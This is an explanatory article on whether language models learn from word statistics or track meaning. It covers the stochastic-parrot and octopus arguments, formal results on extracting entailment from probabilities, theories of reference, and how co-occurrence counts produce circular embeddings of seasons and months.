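# Do Language Models Learn Rules from Word Frequencies or from Meaning? The Evidence and the Interpretability Tests

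## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, estimate which piece of text comes next. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Some linguists and AI researchers hold that these models produce fluent text from word statistics alone. On this view, a model builds its own internal rules from how often words occur together, nothing ties those rules to what the words mean, and nothing limits which rules can form. Opponents reply that a network cannot predict text well for long without tracking what the text is about.

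Both camps can be partly right, because a model can learn from statistics and also track meaning. But the two can lead to different completions of a sentence such as "The capital of Australia is". Sydney plausibly appears near the word "Australia" more often than Canberra does, since it is the country's best-known city. If so, a rule that picks the city most often mentioned with Australia gives Sydney, while a rule that picks the country's capital gives Canberra.

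### How a model learns to predict text

Software first cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The model then estimates the probability of token wₙ given all the tokens before it. Gomes and Shyam (2024) write this conditional probability as P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁) in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. For the example, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including "Canberra", "Sydney" and, with a small probability, "not".

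Training starts with random weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers. The network receives a stretch of real text and computes probabilities for the next token, which a formula called the cross-entropy loss then scores. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln P(the token that came next). If the text continues with "Canberra" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51; at a probability of 0.05, it is 3.0. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, according to *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by Millière and Buckner (2026).

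Suppose a context occurs a thousand times in the training text, 900 times before "Canberra" and 100 times before "Sydney". The average loss is −0.9 ln P(Canberra) − 0.1 ln P(Sydney), which is lowest when the model assigns them probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. The ideal output therefore matches the frequencies in the text, and the formula has no term for which city is the capital or whether a statement is true.

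The model processes its input through a series of layers, often dozens of them. Each token first becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that does not depend on the sentence around it. Each layer then revises the vectors, largely through attention, which lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, weighted by relevance. At the word "is" in the example, a layer can mix in information from "capital" and "Australia", and the vector at that position after the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token. The numbers computed at each layer are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. If a model has internal rules, they lie in how the weights turn some activations into others, and researchers can look for them there.

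This first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it on sample prompts with good answers, and after that on people's rankings of competing answers. These later stages change what the network learns from. For example, a person who ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney" gives the network a signal about correctness that word counts don't contain.

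### The claim and its history

This suspicion predates today's language models. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued, against the statistical models of his day, that being grammatical is different from being frequent. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are nonsense and ungrammatical. He thought a statistical model might treat the two as equally remote from English. Millière and Buckner consider this older scepticism badly damaged, because modern models' predictions respond to abstract sentence structure. But that evidence concerns grammar, and the newer critics focus on meaning.

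The best-known statement of this view comes from the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which is mostly about the social harms of large models, describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". They gave several reasons. A language pairs forms with meanings, and the training data contain only the forms. Models of the time also no longer appeared to understand test questions once researchers removed accidental cues from them. And human speakers have intentions and build a picture of their listener's mind, whereas text from a language model, they argued, rests on no communicative intent, no model of the reader and no model of the world.

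That last item differs in kind from the others because whether a network contains a model of the world is a question about its activations. The 2021 paper inferred its answer from the training data without looking inside a model.

The idea that nothing limits the rules comes from another source, the newspaper essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, in which Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) wrote that such programs are "unlimited in what they can 'learn'". They argued that children are born with a grammar that admits only certain languages, while the programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. The essay also has its own version of the Sydney problem. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that John is so stubborn that nobody can talk to him. A program might instead take it to mean that John will not talk to someone or other, by analogy with "John ate", which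 means that John ate something or other. The essay presents this as a likely error but does not report testing the sentence on a model.

The 2021 paper's co-authors have since diverged in their views. Bender (2024) kept the label in a lecture titled *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, restated the idea more narrowly in a 2026 blog post. As she describes it, training attaches to each piece of text numerical information about the sequences in which it tends to occur, and the model then reproduces short spans that make a probable continuation. It is not designed to play back whole passages. She exempts the larger AI systems that companies build around models, and she defends the phrase as a guard against the common mistake of assuming that human-like output comes from a human-like mechanism. That warning is fair, but it leaves open what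 the mechanism is.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven separate claims that people make under the parrot label and rates how well each has held up. It rates as dead the claims that models are Markov chains (simple tables of which token follows which) and that they cannot update on new evidence. It rates as "ill / dead" the claims that their competence is brittle pattern-matching and that they use the wrong kind of internal process for reasoning. The claim that they lack real goals is rated ill. The last two claims are that models bear no social accountability and that they lack some non-computational ingredient such as a soul. The post considers these unkillable because no experiment bears on them. The list is useful even to a reader who doubts some of the verdicts, because it separates out the claims about accountability, goals and souls,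 which have little to do with word frequency. A critic who falls back on those claims has changed the subject. But the list has no separate entry for reference, the link between a word and a thing in the world, and the 2021 paper's argument about form and meaning relies heavily on it.

### Four questions in one claim

For testing, the claim about frequency and meaning splits into four questions:

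1. Origin: do the rules come from the statistics of text?
2. Content: do the model's internal states stand for word patterns, or for what the text says?
3. Control: when word patterns and content point to different continuations, which of them decides the output?
4. Limits: does anything restrict which rules can form?

We can tell without an experiment where a base model's information comes from. Its weights start out random, and only the prediction loss on text changes them. The network's design influences what it learns easily, but anything it has learned about Australia came from the corpus. Chatbots are trained further on human rankings and other rewards, which qualifies this answer for them but doesn't reverse it.

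The other three questions remain open. Two networks could be trained on the same corpus with the same loss and still learn different rules. One might store, for each country, the city that occurs most often near the country's name, while the other stores the capital. These are the same city for most countries, including France, Japan and Egypt, but not for Australia, Canada or Turkey. Both networks learned their rule from text statistics, so a rule's origin doesn't determine its content. A third network might store both rules and let one override the other, which is the question of control. A fourth might store the most-mentioned city plus a short list of exceptions, and would answer correctly for every country on the list without anything one would want to call a grasp of capitals. The exceptions do push training away from storing only the most frequent city, since a network that predicts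 Sydney has a higher loss each time the text continues with "Canberra", but they don't determine which rule replaces it.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because developers pretrain a model to predict tokens, all it does is predict tokens, and so it cannot reason. They object that this argument leaves out the later training stages and treats the training objective as a full description of what the system does. Gomes and Shyam note that scaling laws, which are formulas for forecasting a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data, are poor at forecasting how it will do on tests of reasoning. We therefore can't tell from a low loss which rules produced it.

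*Language Models Model Language* (2025) accepts the critics' premise that models learn from word frequencies and uses it against them. It adopts the linguist Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts and that frequency organises it. If so, a model that has absorbed the frequencies has absorbed the language, and the demand for deeper "grounded meaning" comes from the critics' theories. Few philosophers would go that far, but the argument does show that "it learned from frequencies" is not a refutation by itself.

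### Kinds of frequency

"Frequency" covers several quantities, and the claim changes with each.

The crudest measure is how often a single word occurs. It would favour "Sydney" over "Canberra" in every sentence, whether or not the sentence was about Australia. The next is co-occurrence, the number of times two words appear near each other in a corpus. Co-occurrence is behind the Sydney answer, and it can mislead even when every sentence in the corpus is true. For example, "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales" is correct, but it raises the count of "Sydney" near "capital".

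Before neural networks took over, n-gram models instead used counts of short sequences to predict each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer. Such a model would look up what has followed "capital of Australia is" and would probably find Canberra, because people who write that phrase mostly get it right. The phrase is therefore a poor test, since a table of five-word strings can pass it. To tell whether a model has learned the relation between a country and its capital, an experimenter needs an unusual wording, such as "The country whose largest city is Sydney has its parliament in".

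The full distribution of continuations gives, for every possible context of any length, the share of cases in which each token comes next. Training aims to approximate this distribution, but no corpus contains it as a table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token sequences. Most are gibberish, but even among sensible prompts of a few dozen words, nearly all are new, so there is no count to copy. The network's output then depends on how it generalises from prompts in its training data, and the rule it uses could be about words or about countries.

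A critic who says that models rely on frequency in this widest sense is saying only that they predict text, since anything that helps prediction would count, including knowledge of geography. The claim is substantive when it says that models rely on co-occurrence, short sequences, or some other pattern that can be specified without reference to what the text means. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reads the 2021 definition this way, as a description of Markov chains, and easily refutes it. That reading is a little unfair, because Bender, Gebru and colleagues themselves contrasted n-gram models with transformers (the present design, which uses attention), which take in much longer stretches of text. They denied that the longer stretch brings meaning with it.

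Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who accepts that models produce text found nowhere in their training data but holds that they succeed only close to familiar examples. Testing this view requires prompts that are far from anything in the training data, and it is hard to say how far is far enough.

### Senses of meaning

"Meaning" is also ambiguous. One sense is reference, which concerns whether the token "Canberra" picks out the actual city when a model outputs it. Sceptics say it does not, because the model has been trained only on words. A well-known thought experiment about an octopus tapping a telegraph cable illustrates this. Philosophers who follow Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam hold that a name refers through a chain of use that goes back to when the name was first given, and some of them argue that models inherit such chains from human text. Either way, reference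 does not help to choose between the two rules, because if a model's words refer at all, "Sydney" refers to Sydney, and the answer is meaningful but false. Inspecting activations could not by itself settle whether the words refer, because on the Kripke-Putnam view much of what fixes reference lies outside the network.

Meaning can also be defined by inference. In conceptual role semantics, a word's meaning is its place in a web of inferences. For example, if Canberra is the capital of Australia, then Sydney is not, and a foreign ambassador to Australia probably works in Canberra. This sense of meaning does yield predictions about a network. Gomes and Shyam point out that the parrot picture gives no reason to expect internal structure for concepts that generalise, or to expect a change to one token to affect different but conceptually related ones. If an experimenter alters a model so that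 it names Perth as the capital, and the model then also places the ambassador in Perth, that is evidence against the model using a rule about a single string of words.

A third sense is the situation that a text describes, whether real or not. For example, the prompt could come from a novel in which parliament has moved from Canberra to Perth, and end with a character saying "The capital of Australia is now". The right continuation is "Perth", even though neither word association nor the facts would give that answer. A model could also get this right by copying a city name from a few lines earlier, so the passage needs to mention other cities too.

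Bender and her co-authors care most about the speaker's intent. Suppose a text reads, "The pupil confused the biggest city with the capital, and wrote that the capital of Australia is". The likely next word is "Sydney", and a model that tracks who is speaking and what that person believes should output it, because training rewards predicting what people write, including their mistakes. We therefore can't infer the rule behind the output "Sydney" without knowing the text before it.

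Inference and described situation are the senses that experiments on a model can test most directly, and they suggest a working definition. A meaning-tracking representation is an internal state that changes when a text's content changes, stays the same when only the wording changes, and helps produce the output. In the example, the state should be the same for "The capital of Australia is" and "Australia's seat of government is", but different for "The largest city in Australia is". A surface rule is an internal pattern whose use depends on which words or sentence structures appear together, regardless of their content.

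The definition requires that a state carry information about a feature and that the system use that information. Millière and Buckner find both requirements in most philosophical theories of representation. They add that a genuine representation can be wrong, which requires some standard for what the state is supposed to indicate. They look for that standard in the system's history, specifically in what training selected the state to do. For example, a network makes a mistake about Australia if it outputs "Sydney" because an internal state wrongly marks Sydney as the capital, but not if it outputs the same word without ever having had a state for capitals.

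### When the two conflict, and what limits the rules

A network can contain both the relation and the association, so finding the relation in the network does not show that it controls the output. The network computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, so that P(Canberra) / P(Sydney) = e^(s_C − s_S), where s_C and s_S are the two scores. Suppose, as a simplification, that one part of the network responds to the association and adds 2 to the score for Sydney, while another responds to the relation and adds 3 to the score for Canberra. The difference of 1 makes Canberra about 2.7 times as probable as Sydney. If the prompt first mentions Sydney several times, so that the association adds 4 instead of 2, Sydney becomes about 2.7 times as probable as Canberra, even though the part that responds to the relation has not changed.

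A model can therefore have a strong surface rule and still answer correctly, or represent the fact well and still answer wrongly. Psychologists call this the gap between performance and competence. To test a claim about rules, it is more useful to measure how much the rule and the representation each contribute, and over what range of prompts, than whether the model passes.

The claim that models are unlimited in what they can learn is false if taken literally. Millière and Buckner cite mathematical results that bound what a transformer can compute under given constraints, and evidence that a model's capacity to memorise is finite. The training loss also penalises any rule that predicts badly. This leaves open the narrower claim that these limits have nothing to do with meaning or with the structure of human language. The "equal ease" that Chomsky and colleagues assert is one form of this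 claim, which researchers can test by training networks on invented languages that no human community could have.

Rules that make the same predictions throughout the training text have the same loss, so the loss can't determine which one a network learns. One surface rule is "after 'Australia', give Canberra if the word 'capital' has appeared, and otherwise Sydney". It would work well on a great deal of ordinary prose, but it gives Canberra instead of Sydney after "The capital of Australia lies southwest of the country's largest city, which is".

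## Formal arguments about learning meaning from text alone

Some critics think it makes no difference which rule training selects, because nothing learned from text alone could be about meaning. The best-known argument for this view is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by the linguists Bender and Koller (2020). They wrote when BERT and GPT-2 were the leading models, but they meant the argument to cover any system trained only to predict strings, however much text it receives.

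### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. They also recognise standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across contexts, and hold that it too must connect to something outside language. The argument then runs:

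1. A language model's training data contain only form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal to learn that relation.
4. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Premise 1 is true of a base model trained on text, and premise 2 is a definition. So whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 3, which the octopus thought experiment is meant to support.

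Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. B has praised similarly worded messages before, so O replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A reads meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O fails here because it cannot map words such as "stick" to things.

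The claim that O could not pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit seems right, but the claim that O could not give useful advice is less clear. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got "You're not going to get away with this!" Text-only chatbots now answer such questions sensibly, although they were trained on human ratings as well as text. Bender and Koller also answered the objection that a large enough corpus might suffice. They replied that people keep forming new intents, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. But that assumes a learner must either understand or memorise, when it could instead generalise.

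They also said it would seem to count against their argument if software trained on separate collections of text in two languages, without paired sentences, translated as well as software trained on pairs. But they added that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Since they allow that conclusion, no level of performance can refute premise 3. It is more useful to ask what information about meaning a body of text contains.

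Programming languages make this question precise, because a program's meaning is roughly the function from its inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller imagined training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample outputs, and thought it would have no way to execute a program when asked. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, in which programmers state what a piece of code should return. Bender and Koller answered that a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That would already be partial grounding, a connection between symbols and something beyond them.

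### What a learner can get from assertions

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized the dispute about unit tests in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. Programmers mostly write assertions that hold, so a line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" is a clue to how assignment works. To find the most a learner could get from such assertions, they gave it an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ (the text on either side of it), the oracle returns 1 when ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ and 0 otherwise.

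After a finite number of questions to the oracle, the learner must produce a representation μ(e) of each expression e. A separate procedure, δ, takes two representations and a context and decides, without using the oracle, whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If δ is always right, the learner has "emulated" the language's meaning. The language isn't specified in advance, so the same learner has to work for every language in a given class.

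Emulation is possible for languages that are strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example. To represent an expression e, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals e, and returns the position of the first match. For both "2+2" and "1+3" the first match is "4", so both get the same position, and δ only has to check that the positions are equal. But the position is only a label, and any other consistent labelling would work as well. The learner has recovered which expressions mean the same, but nothing in the procedure links "2+2" or "1+3" to the number four.

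Without transparency, emulation can be impossible. Merrill and colleagues describe programs containing a function, leq(), that returns whether n < M. Each program states n, but M is a hidden constant that differs from language to language and may be infinite. Suppose M is infinite and the learner checks whether leq() equals True for n = 3, 10 and 500. The answer is yes each time, as it would be if M were 501, so the learner forms the same representations in both cases. At n = 501, however, leq() is True in one language and False in the other, and δ must get one of them wrong. Checking larger values of n doesn't help, because M could always be a finite number just above the largest n checked.

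Merrill and colleagues read this as support for Bender and Koller, but the support is weaker than it seems, because a learner that can run the programs has the same problem. It would see True printed for 3, 10 and 500 and still not know whether M is 501 or infinite. Finite evidence does not determine an unlimited rule, and this kind of grounding doesn't change that. The definition also permits no errors. If n has an upper bound, the problem goes away, because the learner can find where the answers change by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for n up to a million. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural language, though they expect it to be harder, since the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things no text mentions.

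### Reading entailment from sentence probabilities

People seldom write that two expressions are equal, but they tend to avoid contradicting or repeating themselves. After "I have two cats", few people would add "I don't have a cat" or "I have a cat", but "One is orange" would be natural. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) used this habit in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* to recover entailment, the relation in which y is true in every situation where x is true.

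Their proof assumes cooperative speakers of the kind the philosopher Paul Grice described, who try to be truthful and informative without wasting words. Having said x, a speaker with beliefs w says y next with probability

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α · I(y | x; w) − c(y)).

Here I is the information that y adds for a listener who has already taken in x, c(y) is the cost of saying y, which is higher for longer sentences, and α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. The listener absorbs everything the first time, so an entailed sentence adds exactly zero information. The final assumption is an ideal model, whose probabilities match those of the speakers' texts perfectly. If $ marks the end of a text, the theorem is that x entails y if and only if

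p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

Let x be "I have two cats" and y be "I have a cat". After x, neither y nor stopping adds information, so only their costs matter and the left side is e^(c($) − c(y)). Repeating y after y adds no information either, so the right side is the same. If y costs 3 more than stopping, the ratio is about 0.05. Suppose speakers stop after "I have two cats" in 20% of cases and say "I have a cat" next in 1%. If they stop after "I have a cat" in 10% of cases, they repeat it in 0.5%. Both ratios are 0.05, as the theorem requires.

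In the other direction, "I have a cat" does not entail "I have two cats", so someone with two cats has reason to add the second sentence. If speakers add it in 2.5% of cases and stop in 10%, as before, the ratio is 0.25. The ratio for saying "I have two cats" twice is still 0.05 if both sentences take the same effort to say. The two ratios differ, so the test shows no entailment.

The "if" half of the theorem, from equal ratios to entailment, has an exception. According to an erratum cited in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the two sides can also be equal when y nearly contradicts x. Apart from that exception, someone who had never seen a cat could work out from probabilities alone which sentences follow from which. Premise 3 therefore fails for entailment, provided speakers behave as assumed, but it still holds for reference. If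 we exchanged cats and dogs in the interpretation of the whole language, every entailment would stay the same, so a reader could not work out from entailments which animal "cat" stands for.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result. Suppose that whenever two candidate interpretations of a language disagree about a semantic relation, at least one text has a different probability under each. Then there is a rule for determining that relation from the probabilities. The condition is mild because what people mean affects what they write. But the proof doesn't provide the rule, and computing it may be impossible.

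Even entailment is impractical to learn by counting sentences. They estimated that checking four-word sentences by their frequencies would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on, and that ten-word sentences would take 10¹⁷. A model therefore has to generalise to sentences it has not seen, and they doubted that ordinary training would teach it to do this accurately. The formula relies on the probability of saying y twice, which is so rare in real text that a bad estimate barely affects the loss.

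Researchers recovered entailments, with better than chance accuracy, from models trained on text from simulated speakers of a language with seven utterances and three possible worlds. One was a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the two before it. Few people would say such a model understands entailment, so extracting entailment from a model's probabilities with an outside formula doesn't show that the model has an internal state for it.

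### The test on real models

To test the theorem on real models, Merrill and colleagues rewrote it as a score:

E(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

The score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it doesn't. In the cat example, it is 0 in one direction and log 5, about 1.6, in the other. They computed it on four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment, using the smallest and largest models from each of six families. The models ranged from a GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion.

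The score separated entailed pairs from other pairs well above chance, though imperfectly, and better language models generally separated them better. But entailed pairs had higher scores, not lower ones as the theory predicts, which means that the models assigned entailed continuations a higher probability than the theory allows. When Merrill and colleagues fitted the weights of the four terms with a simple regression, the results broadly matched the reversed formula. On sentences they had built to test "and" and "or", however, the original direction worked better.

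They attribute this to people repeating themselves more than Grice's ideal speakers do. They searched books, news, Wikipedia and other sources for sentences that the five preceding sentences already entailed. After they removed mistakes by hand, the share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimate that ideal speakers would produce at most about one in 100,000. About 44% of the cases were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains of a lemon in his beer and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

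Repetition to guard against being misheard did not explain the reversal, since a version of the formula that corrects for it still gave reversed results. Speakers' tendency to state conclusions may explain it better. If x makes y easier to take in, a speaker has a reason to say y after x even though y adds no information. On this account, irrelevant material in x should lower the score. It did in the largest models, for instance when "James lives in Tokyo" came between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France", but smaller models gave mixed results.

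A surface rule could produce some of the same pattern, because entailed sentences often reuse words from the sentence before and these models are prone to copying. The researchers' length-based baseline doesn't rule this out. Their template sentences are harder to explain by shared words. "Olivia saw Mia" entails "Mia was seen" but not "Olivia was seen", and each candidate reuses one name. The reversed score also did better than the original score on such pairs. But a rule that favours the last person named would also choose "Mia was seen".

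The probabilities therefore carry some information about entailment, as the general theorem suggests, but the theory of speakers meant to extract that information is wrong in important respects. Anyone using the score has to know beforehand which direction applies to each kind of sentence.

### Does the answer lie inside the model?

In Bender and Koller's view, a model that recovered entailments would still not have learned meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers thought that text alone could give a model some non-trivial understanding of language. Three philosophical replies to the octopus thought experiment differ on whether examining a model's activations could settle the question.

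Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a model could learn meaning from text alone. They rely on conceptual role semantics, which treats a concept's links to other concepts as more important to its meaning than reference. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although neither term refers to an object. Similarly, what matters about a postage stamp is that one pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. Its typical look doesn't define the term, since a country could issue glass stamps or sell them only online. Text carries evidence about such roles because people with those concepts wrote it, much as the moon's movements carry evidence about gravity. On this view, the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as its appearance, but may have other parts.

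If roles are relations between internal states, then neither the training data nor the training objective can show which meanings a model has. This blocks Bender and Koller's inference from the data, but it equally blocks inferring meaning from good answers. Piantadosi and Hill themselves rely on good answers when they call the evidence so far promising. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, draw on the same tradition for a stricter test that experimenters can apply: an internal state represents something only if it helps cause the model's behaviour concerning that thing and explains why that behaviour succeeds. But Millière and Buckner doubt that learned correlations amount to inferential roles at all, and they point out that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed the theory, required those roles to link perception with action.

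Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that the history of a model's input text may be enough to connect its words to the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), which opposes their view, recounts their example of Lucy, who has picked up the name "Peano" from other people and whose only belief about the mathematician is false. She still refers to him because the people she learned the name from did. A model trained on those people's writing might do the same.

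On this account, we cannot tell from a model's activations whether its words refer to anything. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one was trained on human writing and the other on random output that happened to match it letter for letter. Their activations would be the same for every prompt, yet only the first would have a word for Peano. By the same reasoning, a trigram table built from human text might also have a word for him. An externalist can therefore accept that a model's words refer without deciding whether the model runs on surface rules.

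The main objection, made in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that speakers must intend to refer to Peano, even if they may not need to know anything true about him. Millière and Buckner survey the replies. Koch argues that a design that reproduces past usage can stand in for the intention, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder case, in which a model invents a name for part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters, so there is no earlier use for it to inherit. If new names require intentions, and intentions are internal states, then a model's internals become relevant again. Lederman and Mahowald, however, would ascribe intentions wherever doing so best explains the behaviour.

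*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat reference as the central one, but take no position on whether models understand anything. Mollo and Millière combine the two approaches by requiring that an internal state carry information about something in the world and that it have acquired the function of doing so. Researchers can look in the network for the information and its effect on the output, but they would also need the training record, because the function comes from training.

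Next-token prediction seems to select a model's internal states only for how well they help predict text. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, later training on human preferences can give those states the function needed for grounding, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. On this view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Mollo and Millière also allow that some models achieve grounding in limited domains without preference training. A weakness of the appeal to preferences is that raters reward what they believe, so a rater who thinks Sydney is Australia's capital favours whatever internal state produces "Sydney".

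## How word counts shape a model's internal geometry

Whether a model's words refer to anything may depend on facts outside the network, but researchers can measure how far word counts determine the structure inside it. Some of their best evidence favours the critics. When they plot a language model's activations for the names of the twelve months, the points form a circle in calendar order. Much the same circle comes out of a table that records only how often pairs of words appear near each other, so the circle alone doesn't show that the model has learned how the year works.

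### From counts to vectors

To build such a table, software slides a window of a few words along a corpus and records which words fall inside it together. Let P_ij be the share of all recorded pairs that consist of words i and j, and P_i the share that word i has of all words. If words occurred independently of one another, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

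PMI(i, j) = log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)].

Suppose "winter" makes up 0.1% of a corpus and "spring" 0.2%. If words were paired at random, two pairs in a million would consist of these two words. If the corpus has three in a million, the ratio is 1.5 and the PMI, its natural log, is about 0.41. Unlike a raw co-occurrence count, the ratio corrects for how common each word is. "Sydney" has a high PMI with "Australia" only if the two words appear together more often than chance would produce, given their separate frequencies.

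PMI has an awkward property, which is that it falls to minus infinity for words that never meet. A close relative, the normalised co-occurrence matrix M*, avoids this:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)].

For "winter" and "spring" this gives (3 − 2) / 2.5 = 0.4, almost the same as the PMI. The result always lies between −2 and 2, and is 0 for pairs of words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts.

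Word2vec, a method from 2013, connects this table to neural networks. It trains a very small network to give each word a vector. Training adjusts the vectors so that words found together have a large dot product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) and randomly paired words have a small one. The result is a static word embedding, in which each word has the same vector in every sentence. These vectors became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. For example, king − man + woman is close to queen.

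Levy and Goldberg proved in 2014 that if the vectors could have as many coordinates as they needed, word2vec's dot products would equal the PMI values, apart from some weighting. Real embeddings have a few hundred coordinates for tens of thousands of words, so they can only approximate the table, and nobody knew which approximation training finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked it out for a slightly simplified version. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that holds for small vectors, and chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. Up to constants, the loss then becomes

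‖W Wᵀ − M*‖²,

where W holds one embedding per row. This is the sum, over all pairs of words, of the squared gap between their dot product and their entry in M*.

A standard theorem of linear algebra gives the best W. An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one per word. Multiplying it by M* only rescales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. An embedding with d coordinates uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If φ_μ(i) is the entry for word i in eigenvector μ, with eigenvalue λ_μ, then coordinate μ of the word's vector is φ_μ(i) √λ_μ. The corpus counts therefore determine the word vectors up to a rotation, which doesn't change their dot products.

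The proof covers the simplified loss. With arbitrary weights, the same problem is computationally intractable in general, so the evidence for word2vec itself is experimental. When trained on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified version and the original learned similar features at a similar pace and did about equally well on standard tests. Least-squares fits to plain PMI do markedly worse, because they are determined mostly by word pairs that almost never occur together.

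### Four seasons on a circle

A small invented table shows how a circle can come out of this. Let the entries of M* be 1.0 for a season's name with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

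Each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place. With the seasons in the same order, the eigenvectors are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, with eigenvalue 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9
- (1, 0, −1, 0)/√2, with eigenvalue 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9
- (0, 1, 0, −1)/√2, also with eigenvalue 0.9
- (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, with eigenvalue 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3

Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the words' coordinates. The coordinate for eigenvalue 1.9 is 0.69 for all four words, so it shows only that they belong together. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0.9 put winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points are evenly spaced, in the order of the year, on a circle of radius √(0.9/2), or about 0.67. The remaining coordinate is 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn. Taking dot products over all four coordinates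 reproduces the table. For winter and summer, the dot product is 0.475 − 0.45 + 0.075 = 0.1.

An embedding limited to three coordinates would drop the last one and keep the circle. The circle also forms early in training. In Karkada and colleagues' solution, a coordinate with eigenvalue λ takes about (1/λ) ln(λ/s²) units of time to grow, where s² is its small initial variance. If s² is 0.0001, the shared coordinate takes about 5 units, the circle 10 and the last coordinate 27.

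The cycle of the year follows from a regularity in the word counts, without anyone building it into the algorithm. How strongly two season names are associated in the counts depends only on how many steps apart the seasons are.

### Months, years and states

Real text has this regularity to a good approximation, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) call it translation symmetry in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They counted how often the 25,000 most frequent words appeared within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. For pairs of months, M* depends mostly on the interval between them and falls roughly exponentially as it grows.

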